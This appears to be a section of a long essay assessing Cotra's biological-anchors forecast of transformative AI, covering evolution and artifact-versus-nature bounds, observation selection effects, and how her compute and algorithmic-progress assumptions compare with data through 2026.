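Humbali's first premise is sound, but his second is false as he states it. The brain provides one measurement of a quantity that probably matters, not a count of successes and failures. His third premise could be true without helping his argument, because a poor starting point is still poor when nobody has a better one. His fourth has no support. Without the second and fourth premises, an uncertain forecaster doesn't have to center her distribution on the biological estimate.

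Cotra may still have reasons to put some probability there. Shulman's argument is a reason to track computation, and the difficulty of the tasks provides some link between brains and machines. After reviewing these arguments, Astral Codex Ten concluded that her report justified an update that was not "literally zero". That seems about right for the biological figures alone, but a bit harsh on her work on prices, spending and training data.

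The fictional Open Philanthropy points out that a forecaster who discards the brain's figure still has to get her probabilities from somewhere. Yudkowsky doesn't offer a replacement. He declines to name a median year, although he concedes that his behaviour implies one well before 2050. He advises people who must use probabilities to admit that the numbers come from intuition and not to expect them to be very good.

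## What biology can bound: existence, artifacts against nature, and evolution's search

Biology may still help a forecaster who rejects the brain's compute as the centre of her forecast. The brain proves that general intelligence is possible, and estimates of the computation behind it might give a soft upper bound on what AGI would need. Engineers have also built their own versions of many things found in nature, and those cases show how artifacts usually compare with their natural counterparts.

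### What an existence proof gives

Epoch AI describes Cotra as treating the brain as a "proof of concept" for general intelligence. Yudkowsky agrees that brains show the problem has a solution, and in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he counts the eventual arrival of AGI among the few predictable facts about the future, partly for that reason. He doesn't think this helps predict when AGI will arrive, just as people who foresaw aeroplanes and nuclear weapons did not foresee that they would arrive in 1903 and 1945.

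An existence proof also gives little information about how much computation general intelligence needs. Humbali suggests that the only way to get general intelligence might be to simulate a brain down to its neurotransmitters, which would take far more computation than Moravec's figure. Yudkowsky finds this far-fetched and expects a mind could run on fewer operations than the brain uses. One of his reasons is that evolution has refined some of its products much more than others. ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes the molecule cells use as fuel, is more than 1.5 billion years old and may be close to 100% efficient. By his figures, the brain's computation is about 500,000 times less efficient than physics allows. General intelligence is much newer than neurons, so he expects it to be even further from the best possible design.

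The step from energy to software is only an analogy, but it matters for the comparisons below. Most of the organs that engineers have tried to match are very old, and nature's lead over engineers may be larger for those organs than for general intelligence.

### Bounding a date instead of pinpointing it

The argument for a soft upper bound is simple. If some method would produce transformative AI with R FLOP, developers who can afford R will use that method or a cheaper one. So the probability that transformative AI has arrived by year t is at least

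P(the method works) × P(R is affordable by t) × P(everything else is ready by t)

where each factor assumes that the earlier ones hold. If all three are 80%, the probability is at least 51%. Cheaper methods can only raise it.

Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defends Cotra's model on these grounds. He concedes most of the criticisms he has heard. The model assumes that developers will train one huge network by brute trial and error, which he thinks unlikely, and that compute is the only serious obstacle, which it probably isn't. He says that, unlike climate models, which are meant to include every major influence on temperature, Cotra's model leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter, so he doesn't read its median as the most likely date.

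He uses it to decide which probabilities would be hard to defend:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

Cotra projects that by 2060 developers could afford to train networks ten times the size of a brain on tasks where a single attempt takes enormous computation. They would also have had 40 years to find better algorithms and collect data. Karnofsky would be "mildly surprised" if that were not enough. He would normally translate mild surprise into a probability of 60 to 65%, but he lowers it to 50% because he thinks a claim this large carries a burden of proof. By 2100 developers could afford as much computation as all animals in history have performed.

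The bounding argument supports the lower ends of these ranges much better than the upper ends. Showing that a certain amount of compute would be enough gives no reason to doubt that less would do. Karnofsky does use the model in the other direction for 2036, since there would hardly be enough compute by then if long-horizon training turned out to be necessary. But in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* he says that his case against earlier dates rests mostly on the burden of proof and the lack of strong arguments for them. He adds that nothing in Cotra's report should change the mind of someone who expects AGI soon for reasons unrelated to biology.

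Yudkowsky objects that forecasters should not take a median from a figure they know is too high. This objection does not apply to Karnofsky's defence, which gives up the median, but Cotra's central estimate is still open to it.

The bound depends on whether Cotra's method would work. If so, AGI should come sooner than her figure implies. If not, her figure may be too low, and Yudkowsky can't also call it a predictable overestimate. He therefore had to separate his doubts about the method, which he thinks would probably fail, from his own expectation of an earlier date. Karnofsky thinks something fairly close to the language models of the time would be a strong contender, given enough compute and decades of further innovation.

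So they disagree mainly about the first factor in the formula. The brain doesn't settle this, because it shows that a network of that size can be generally intelligent but not that gradient descent would find one.

The last factor is also in doubt. One commenter on Karnofsky's reply, who had worked on tests for language models, argued that suitable data and training environments might be as serious an obstacle as compute. GPT-3 could learn from existing text, but nobody knew whether that text contained enough to teach general understanding. Another commenter replied that money can buy data. A company spending $10 billion on a training run could spend a tenth as much to pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year for five years. Karnofsky agreed with the first commenter on most of the specifics but kept his estimates, because he expected people to focus on data once compute was plentiful. His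 expectation is plausible over 40 years but much less so over five.

A bound on the compute needed for AGI can be informative even if nobody ever uses that much. Suppose a forecaster spreads her probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between the largest training run so far and the bound. Each gets 5% if there are 20 but only 2.5% if there are 40, so the higher bound halves the probability she gives to AGI arriving from the next few years of growth in compute. The even spread is her own assumption and doesn't come from biology.

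### Organs and machines

Comparisons between artifacts and their natural counterparts come closer to a real reference class, because there are many of them. Cotra drew on an informal set when she multiplied her lifetime estimate by 1,000. It suggests that human designs typically need 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as natural ones for the same performance, and that manufacturing costs differ by a further factor of 100 to 10,000. The individual cases vary a good deal:

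| Artifact and counterpart | Measure | Artifact's result |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine and kidney | Average power | about 340 times worse |
| Artificial heart and heart | Energy used | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Solar panel and leaf | Share of sunlight converted | up to 10 times better |
| Solar panel and water plant | Time to repay the energy invested | about 8,000 times worse |
| Camera sensor and eye | Performance for a given power | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |
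| V100 graphics chip and brain | FLOP per joule | 10 to 100 times worse |

A solar panel converts sunlight more efficiently than a leaf does, by a margin that ranges from slight to severalfold. But a panel takes about 4,000 days to produce energy worth its purchase price, while the fastest-growing water plants double in about half a day. The efficiency comparison matters if you already have the panel, and the time comparison if you still have to buy it.

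The manufacturing figures are especially rough. A brain contains about 2 kilowatt-hours of energy in its fats and proteins. Matching its speed takes about 20 V100 GPUs, which might cost $60,000 to manufacture. At five cents a kilowatt-hour, that money would buy 1.2 million kilowatt-hours, 600,000 times the energy in the brain. The comparison reduces this ratio to about 100,000 in one place and 10,000 in another. It also converts a machine's whole cost, including wages and equipment, into energy, but for the body it counts only energy. This probably overstates nature's advantage by up to a factor of ten.

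The brain's efficiency is also uncertain because its FLOP per joule depends on its FLOP/s, which is what people are trying to estimate. The comparison assumes that the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts and that the chip achieves 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in practice on 300 watts, which makes the brain 300 times as efficient. If the brain performs only 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, it is 30 times as efficient.

The ratio also changes with time. By the same comparison, computing efficiency improved about a thousandfold between 2000 and the V100, after allowing for differences in what the chips do. If the brain was about 30 times as efficient as the V100, it was about 30,000 times as efficient as the chips of 2000. A forecaster needs the ratio when a technology first becomes useful, which a list of present-day ratios doesn't provide.

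These cases meet the first condition for a base rate fairly well, since somebody has counted several of them, but they are less complete on failures. A kidney machine can save a patient even if it is large and wasteful, but many artificial organs would be useless if they were 100 times less efficient than the real ones, so few people try to build them. Engineers also can't copy functions they don't understand, such as much of what the liver does. The list therefore leaves out some of the natural functions that are hardest to copy, and intelligence may be one of them.

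### How far a joule takes an albatross

AI Impacts (2020) compared the energy efficiency of two animals and ten flying machines using two measures. The first is distance flown per unit of energy. The second multiplies that distance by the flyer's mass, to account for the load a heavy aircraft carries. The table gives the middle estimates for some of these flyers.

| Flyer | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
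|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm, a model aircraft | 0.12 | 32 |
| Airbus Zephyr S, a solar aircraft | 112 | 1,490 |

The butterfly flies about 170 million times as far as the Boeing on the same energy. Adjusted for mass, the Boeing is about three times as efficient as the butterfly. By the same measure, the albatross is more efficient than the Boeing by a factor of less than four, which seems remarkably close for a bird and an airliner.

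The choice of machines matters as much as the measure. *Flights of wonder*, the post announcing the results, said that "Evolution mostly won". In October 2022 AI Impacts added the Zephyr S, which put engineers ahead by about 50 to one on the measure that includes mass. The butterfly still led on distance alone, but its lead fell from about 11,000 to one over the model aircraft to about 235 to one over the Zephyr. The score leaves out what the Zephyr gains from sunlight, which may explain some of its advantage, but it also leaves out what the animals gain from air currents.

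AI Impacts calls this weak evidence about what evolution or engineers could achieve. It chose the cases informally, and it looked for more efficient machines after the first three flyers had surprisingly similar scores. None of the flyers had evolved or been designed only to do well on these measures; an albatross, for example, also has to feed itself and raise chicks.

### Birds, planes and brains

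In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo uses flight to dispute the common argument against early AGI that the brain is so complex, mysterious and efficient that matching it must be a long way off. He replies that evolution tends to produce complex, mysterious and efficient things even when a simple, inefficient design would work almost as well for human purposes. The brain would therefore have these traits whether or not a large, simple neural network could do its job, so they are almost no evidence of how hard the job is.

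The flight figures support him. The Wright Flyer flew even though it was about 50 times less efficient than an albatross when mass is counted, and nearly three million times less efficient than a butterfly in distance per joule alone. Someone in 1900 who thought engineers had to match the butterfly's distance per joule before anyone could fly would have been badly wrong.

Kokotajlo also claims that flight gives weak evidence for taking seriously the lifetime anchor, the compute one brain uses over one upbringing. This is harder to support. The Wright Flyer shows that a crude machine can work despite a large handicap, but a 50-fold handicap and a three-million-fold one are both consistent with the same flight. Multiplying Cotra's unadjusted lifetime estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP by them gives about 5 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. To apply either one to AI, you'd have to know which measure of flight corresponds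 to training compute, which isn't obvious.

His reply to the argument from complexity still holds, because it requires only one good example of a simple design that was enough. But using nature to estimate how much compute is needed requires a ratio that stays roughly stable from case to case, and the cases don't provide one.

### Could a search the size of evolution's be enough?

Evolution avoids the main weakness of a bound based on the brain, since its search is known to have found general intelligence at least once. The argument runs as follows:

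1. Evolution produced human intelligence through mutation and selection, without foresight.
2. The nervous systems involved performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP, by Cotra's estimate.
3. Another search of that size would probably succeed too.
4. Engineers could run such a search, or a better one, for about that much computation.

Few people in this debate dispute the first premise. The second is rough but has held up reasonably well. Ahuja and Schmidt made two estimates from energy, both slightly below Cotra's. They also considered an estimate by the researcher Ege Erdil, which starts from the sunlight reaching the Earth and assumes that life computes as efficiently as physics allows. Erdil's figure is four to six orders of magnitude higher than theirs, but its assumption greatly overstates how efficiently animals such as worms compute.

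Karnofsky pointed out to a commenter that the differences between evolution and engineering don't rule out using evolution's total as an upper bound. The third and fourth premises are a more serious problem.

### The luck of being here to ask

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined the third premise in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Anyone who asks whether evolution can produce intelligence must live somewhere that it did. Even if evolution succeeds on only one planet in a million, the inhabitants of that planet will see that it succeeded there, so they can't infer from their own existence whether success was typical. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

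If a search costs 10⁴¹ FLOP and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of getting one success is

10⁴¹ / p FLOP

With p at one in a million, this is 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

Shulman and Bostrom think the worry has limits, but how far it shrinks depends on how to reason from one's own existence, which is disputed. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence favours theories on which there are more observers. Those include theories on which intelligence evolves easily, so the worry largely disappears. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the observers who actually exist. That doesn't favour theories with more observers in the same way, so answering the worry requires other evidence.

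Some of that evidence comes from animals such as octopuses and crows, which can learn and solve problems. Their ancestors split from ours long before either group had such abilities. Since the selection effect guarantees only that our own ancestors became intelligent, the intelligence of these animals suggests that getting from a simple nervous system to fairly flexible intelligence does not take extraordinary luck. Earlier strokes of luck, such as the origin of life, matter less here because engineers don't need to repeat them.

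No other species has developed science, so this evidence does not cover the step that matters most for AGI. That step could be hard for evolution to find, or it could be one that seldom improves fitness, as Shulman has suggested for animals without hands. Engineers could overcome a lack of fitness benefit by selecting for intelligence directly, but that would not help if suitable designs are extremely rare.

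Timing gives another clue. Suppose intelligence requires n steps, each so improbable that it would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. On the few planets where all of them happen in time, their dates are spread as if at random over the habitable period T. The average gap, including the time left over at the end, is then

T / (n + 1)

If Earth stays habitable for about 5.5 billion years in total, including a billion still to come, this suggests four or five such steps in its whole history. The 600 million years since the first nervous systems leave room for about one. The estimate is crude because it relies on round numbers and a single planet. It also limits only the number of lucky steps, not how unlikely each one was, because steps with odds of one in a thousand and one in a trillion would tend to happen at about the same time on the planets where they happened.

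### Paying for the world as well as the worms

The forecaster Nuño Sempere objected that Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP covers only nervous systems. Animals evolved in a world with food, weather, predators and rivals, and engineers rerunning the search would also have to simulate something in its place. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to extend this objection, found it hard to make progress and surveyed criticisms in general instead.

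Simulating an animal's surroundings probably adds the most compute, relative to simulating its nervous system, for the smallest animals. Cotra allowed 10⁴ FLOP/s for a nematode's nervous system, and simulating the worm's body and its patch of soil would probably take at least that much. If they took 10⁶ FLOP/s per worm, Cotra's total, which leaves out the surroundings, would rise from 10⁴¹ to about 10⁴³ FLOP, because nematodes account for much of it. The same 10⁶ FLOP/s would be negligible next to the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a human brain.

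In the comments on his reply to Yudkowsky, Karnofsky suggests a way to reduce the compute needed to simulate the environment. He thinks most of what made the human environment challenging was competition with other people, and that AI systems competing with one another might provide the same pressure without a detailed simulation of how to find food. Much of the environment would then consist of other agents, whose computation is already in the total. This seems reasonable for the later stages of human evolution, but it's less clear that competition alone would have been enough for apes to evolve from worms. Karnofsky still expects the approach to need a lot of compute.

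Together, bad luck and an environment that takes a lot of compute to simulate could raise the bound by many orders of magnitude. An increase of six orders of magnitude would delay the point at which the search becomes affordable by about 25 years, at the pace Cotra assumed once spending reaches its ceiling. The search might never become affordable, because she also expected prices and algorithms to stop improving at some point. Still, dropping the evolution estimate entirely would take only about five percentage points off her 78% for 2100, because she gave it 10% of the weight and, by Karnofsky's account, it implies about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century. Karnofsky relies on the estimate more heavily for his own 2100 figure, although he also counts on someone finding a method that needs less compute within 80 years.

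## How the 2020 forecast compares with what happened

Cotra's median date is still about 25 years away, so any score for her forecast is provisional. Her assumptions about the pace of progress are easier to check, because several years of data now exist. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reviewed them in February 2026. He no longer finds a forecast centred on the 2050s plausible, and says most discussion is now about dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Those dates are also forecasts, so they can't prove Cotra wrong.

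### Growth in effective compute

Alexander compares the forecast with the data using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If developers use four times as much compute and their new algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown eightfold.

Alexander's figures come from John Crox's 2025 report card. Crox checked a model by Tom Davidson, which built on Cotra's work, against data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Alexander applies the results to both Davidson and Cotra.

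| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson expected | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

The 2.8 is the expected total divided by the expected gain from algorithms. Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper, and Alexander credits them with more or less predicting the boom in data centres. But they ignored the length of training runs. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and thinks this source of growth may end after 2027.

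Other estimates differ somewhat. Epoch AI also reports that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines 4.5-fold annual growth in compute with a threefold annual gain from algorithms, for a total of about 13-fold a year. Crox put the total at about 12-fold, compared with 2.5-fold in Davidson's original model.

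The lower figure of 2.5 also matches Cotra's forecast for later decades better than 3.6 does, because her trends in spending, prices and algorithms combine to give roughly 2.5 after 2025. She therefore underestimated the growth of effective compute by at least a factor of three a year, and algorithms account for most of the gap.

### Why one study of image classifiers misled

Cotra took her algorithmic trend mainly from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, which measured how much less computation newer image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. Efficiency improved 44-fold over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

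Cotra also had a little evidence from outside the image study. Commercial software for a standard set of optimisation problems had doubled in speed about every 13 months on fixed hardware, and Christiano thought an older study of six fields was consistent with doubling times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra chose a slower rate of improvement than the image study found, because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but couldn't yet work directly on reducing the compute needed to train a transformative model, since nobody had trained one.

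Alexander says the error arose because matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and hard tasks at the frontier. Christiano's chess comparison similarly depended on the level of play.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests a reason. Some innovations save a larger share of the compute when the training run is larger. The study compared the transformer with the older LSTM design, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. A study of the compute needed to match AlexNet, a small model by today's standards,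 could easily miss such gains.

The extrapolation is long, because the experiments with LSTMs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP. If it holds, most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Developers got more out of both changes each year because they were training larger models. Cotra and her successors multiply growth in compute by growth in efficiency, which treats the two as separate trends. If efficiency gains depend on scale, a slowdown in compute might also slow algorithmic progress.

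### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI piece in February 2026, gives a best guess of about tenfold a year for all software improvements, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This includes better data and the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful one. He adds that he might give different numbers on another day.

Published estimates of software progress, including their error bars, range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and comparing a single pair of models can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. Treating that as a month's progress and compounding it over a year gives 5¹², or about 240 million times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho co-wrote, warns against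 this mistake. Statistical models avoid it but need other assumptions. One of Ho's models assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time, and Parker Whitfill, a critic of the model, argued that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

When measuring algorithmic progress, it also matters whether models are matching existing abilities or reaching new ones. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* examines how little compute a model needs to reach a level of ability that others have already reached. Some of the reduction in compute probably comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Developers still have to train the large model first, so distillation is little evidence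 of how much compute the first transformative model would need.

A simpler comparison gives a lower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge, which Ho calculates as a gain of two to five times a year. Alexander's figure of 3.0 is in that range. Cotra's 1.3 is below the bottom of Ho's very wide interval, so her estimate was almost certainly too low, as Alexander says, but it is still unclear by how much.

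### What the error was worth in years

Alexander describes the model as crossing about 12 orders of magnitude, which is roughly the distance from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to Cotra's medium-horizon estimate. At a constant rate of growth, the wait is

years = orders of magnitude / log₁₀(growth per year)

The wait is about 22 years at growth of 3.6 times a year and about 12 years at 10.7. Changing one input at a time shows where the ten-year difference comes from. Cotra's decision to slow the image study's algorithmic rate added nearly four years, since the study's own rate of 1.7 gives a wait of about 18 years. The study's shortcomings added nearly five more, since a rate of 3.0 gives 13 years. Faster growth in physical compute shortens the wait by a little over another year.

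Alexander also claims that the choice of anchor hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest cancel out and the differences between the horizon lengths are small compared with an error in a growth rate. One can test this with the same formula, starting from 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and using Cotra's medians.

| Anchor | Orders of magnitude to cross | Years at 3.6× | Years at 10.7× |
|---|---|---|---|
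| Lifetime | 5 | 9.0 | 4.9 |
| Short horizon | 8 | 14.4 | 7.8 |
| Genome | 10.5 | 18.8 | 10.2 |
| Medium horizon | 11.5 | 20.6 | 11.2 |
| Long horizon | 15 | 27.0 | 14.6 |
| Evolution | 18 | 32.4 | 17.5 |

Alexander is right that a forecaster who kept only the medium horizon would get about the same answer as Cotra, because it sits near the middle of her range, but someone who believed in a different anchor would not. The lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart, which amounts to about 23 years at the slower growth rate and 13 at the faster one. Even moving from the short horizon to the long one adds about 13 years at the slower rate and 7 at the faster one. Correcting the growth rate changed the forecast by ten years. So the anchors mattered about as much as the growth rate, which Alexander blames, although they matter less when growth is faster.

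The results depend heavily on the simplifying assumption that growth is constant. Cotra expected spending to hit a ceiling, after which effective compute would grow by only about 1.7 times a year. At that pace, growing by the same 13 orders of magnitude would take more than 50 years. This expected slowdown is also why her median was 2052 rather than 2042, the date that 22 years of constant growth from 2020 would give. Growth could instead speed up if AI systems begin to do a large share of AI research.

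### Has anyone passed the lifetime anchor?

The largest training run for which Epoch AI gives an estimate is Grok 4's, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though later models may have used more. Grok 4's run used about 500 times the 10²⁴ FLOP that Cotra estimated, before adjustments, for one brain over one upbringing, and about a twentieth of the 10²⁸ FLOP she reached after them.

Her anchors assume 2020 algorithms, so a fair comparison has to count five years of improvement. The answer depends almost entirely on the rate:

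| Algorithmic gain per year | Grok 4's compute in 2020 terms (FLOP) | Anchors whose median it exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× (Cotra) | 2 × 10²⁷ | none |
| 2× (low end of Ho's interval) | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | lifetime |
| 3× (Alexander's figure) | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | lifetime |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 5 × 10³¹ | lifetime, short horizon |
| 50× (high end of Ho's interval) | 1.6 × 10³⁵ | all but long horizon and evolution |

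At Alexander's rate, Grok 4 passed the lifetime anchor by a factor of 12. The model did not transform the economy, so the anchor's median of 10²⁸ looks too low. This is mild evidence, since the distribution was wide and Cotra gave the anchor only 5% of the weight.

The table may also overstate Grok 4's effective compute, because it applies an average rate of algorithmic progress. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5, and that some people suspect xAI lacked the other laboratories' algorithmic improvements. Ho's figures are also guesses about recent progress, and he doesn't claim that they hold for every year since 2020. Effective compute can tell us little at present, since Grok 4 had passed either none or four of Cotra's six medians, depending on the rate of progress assumed.

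### Time horizons and horizon lengths

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Alexander wrote in February 2026 that models had long since passed tasks that take people seconds, were progressing through tasks that take hours, and would soon reach tasks that take a day. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR has since estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

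Alexander uses these results to judge Cotra's horizon anchors. He rules out the short horizon because models can do hour-long tasks and are not yet AGI. He also doubts the long one, because most human projects take less than a year or can be split into parts that do. He cites the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters that includes Kokotajlo, who guess that AI will start to seriously speed up its own development when its time horizon is between a few weeks and a few months. That range falls between the medians of Cotra's medium and long horizons, which are nine hours and one year.

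But METR's time horizon describes the work a finished model can do, while Cotra's effective horizon length describes how long feedback takes during training. Short feedback can teach a model to do long tasks. Language models, for example, get much of their ability from predicting the next word, which has a horizon of about a second, and some can now do a day's work.

So METR's results don't rule out the short-horizon anchor. They may even support it, because Cotra thought that skills learned on small problems might carry over to large ones, and to some extent they evidently have. This support is uncertain because developers now also train models on longer tasks and don't publish enough for anyone to work out the average horizon. A model that passed 10³¹ effective FLOP without being transformative would count against the short-horizon anchor. Whether any model has passed that level depends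 on the rate of algorithmic progress.

### One bad number or a bad method?

Alexander concludes that Cotra's forecast had a sound structure but got one parameter, the rate of algorithmic progress, badly wrong. AI progress since 2020 did come largely from compute, the trends were smooth enough to measure, and no new paradigm disrupted them. He thinks her report would have looked prescient if she had got that parameter right.

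Alexander gives some credit to an early critic, the blogger nostalgebraist, who had argued that Cotra's whole model amounted to assuming that Moore's Law would continue, since enough decades of cheaper chips would make even rerunning evolution affordable. Alexander rejects this objection because any forecast needs background assumptions, and Moore's Law has not been the deciding one so far. Nostalgebraist's important criticism turned out to be a passing remark that Cotra had taken her algorithmic forecast from one paper about image classifiers and had spent her time on the wrong things.

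Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had two more years of data than Cotra and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. Like Barnett, he thought her model was overconfident because it used single values for the trends. A formal test of those values might have shown how much the forecast depended on algorithmic progress. The model gave only about an 8% chance of affordable transformative AI by 2030, a date that many forecasters now take seriously.

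A critic on the forum LessWrong replied that Alexander was defending a broken method. The critic argued that rough estimates work when you understand each step well enough to be off by only about a factor of two, because some of the errors cancel. Five such errors in random directions combine to a factor of between four and five. If you don't understand one of the steps at all, its error has no limit, and averaging several guesses won't fix it.

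The critic compares Cotra to an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth, with the Second Coming at one end of her range and the arrival of aliens at the other. The extremes may cancel, but they would make you question the rest of her reasoning. The comparison is too harsh as a criticism of the evolution anchor, which makes more sense as a rough upper bound than as a central guess. But it does answer Alexander's point about cancelling, because a plausible average doesn't show that the process behind it was sound.

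Alexander and the critic also disagree about whether a new paradigm has arrived. Since 2024 developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer, which uses more computation each time the model runs. The critic thinks this is the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a finding that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks, and Ho puts the early gain at roughly tenfold. That is a large step for one innovation, but it is one order of magnitude out of 12, or about a year's growth at Alexander's rate, so Alexander seems to be right on this point.

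His claim that Crox got a date of 2030 by putting Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model is less well supported. In Crox's calculation, faster growth alone moved full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from lowering the compute required for AGI from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms. Crox reached the lower figure by guessing that the AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research and working upwards from there. So Crox replaced both the growth rates and the compute requirement that came from biological anchors, and the two changes mattered about equally.

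David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter on the review, found another problem, which Alexander repeated in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that machine learning was about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, using comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of those comparisons don't depend on the state of algorithms in 2020, so she would have reached much the same figure in 2000 or 2040. Alexander had not heard the point before and asked whether everyone had missed it.

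Cotra applied algorithmic progress from 2020 onwards, but if her penalty fits 2000 equally well, she could have started counting then. Those 20 extra years add only 2.3 orders of magnitude at her rate of 1.3 times a year, but 9.5 at a rate of 3.0. Correcting the parameter that Alexander blames therefore creates a problem for his defence, because the choice of starting year then matters much more, and the comparisons with kidneys and leaves don't show which year to choose.

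The critic also says that Yudkowsky's forecast was much better than Cotra's. Yudkowsky was right to expect her forecast to prove too late, if the dates now favoured are roughly correct. Alexander agrees that he reasoned well in expecting that either deep learning would succeed early or somebody would find another route to AGI. But Yudkowsky declined to name a median year, which gave him fewer chances to be visibly wrong, and he suspected that scaled-up GPT models would level off not far beyond GPT-3.

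### What replaced the anchors

Later modellers mostly kept effective compute and looked for a better way to estimate how much of it AGI needs. Epoch AI's Direct Approach uses language models, whose text becomes harder to tell apart from human writing as their training compute increases. Extending that trend gives an estimate of the compute needed before a judge could not distinguish the two, even over a text as long as a scientific paper. A model that good could presumably do the work the paper describes.

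This gives an upper bound, because a model might do the work without imitating people so exactly. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* turns the bound into a central estimate by multiplying each value's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, in orders of magnitude, by five-sevenths. A bound of 10³² FLOP, for example, becomes 10³⁰. Epoch AI thinks the bound is unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high if the current kind of language model remains dominant. Unlike Cotra's method, this one doesn't need a figure for the brain, but it still relies on judgement to get from a bound to a date, as hers did.

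Davidson's 2023 model kept a compute requirement derived from biological anchors but assumed that AI would automate some tasks, including tasks in AI research and chip design, long before it could do all of them. His best guess was that an AI that could do every cognitive task would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as one that could do a fifth of them, weighted by economic value. In the model, AI speeds up the research that helps developers close that gap. According to Alexander, this brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of automation and its economic effects, also took its compute requirement from Cotra's method, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

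The AI Futures team's own forecasts rely more on what AI can already do, and METR's time horizons are an important input. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead put the horizon's doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, a horizon of 16 hours in the spring of 2026 would grow to a month of working time, about 160 hours, around the middle of 2027, after a little over three doublings. It would reach three months of working time early in 2028.

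This calculation is only an illustration, and it has the same weak point as Moravec's. The trend may well continue, at least for a while, but someone has to decide what length of task is enough. The team's range of a few weeks to a few months is a guess, and Alexander warns that the right number on METR's scale might look totally different.

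## Choosing a reference class for an event that has never happened

Forecasts based on time horizons start from what AI systems can do. In an earlier report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tried to forecast AGI without that knowledge. He imagined a hermit who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began with a conference at Dartmouth, and who received one message a year from the outside world. Each message gave the number of AI researchers, the amount of computation they used and whether anyone had built AGI. Davidson asked what probability the hermit should give to AGI by the end of 2036.

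His definition of AGI also requires the programs to cost no more than a human would. The hermit can't tell how close researchers are to that, so he has to compare AGI with other things people have tried to do. His answer depends on which ones he picks.

### One event, many classes

The Victorian logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen and helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures could be correct, but they support opposite conclusions about whether John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, should live there.

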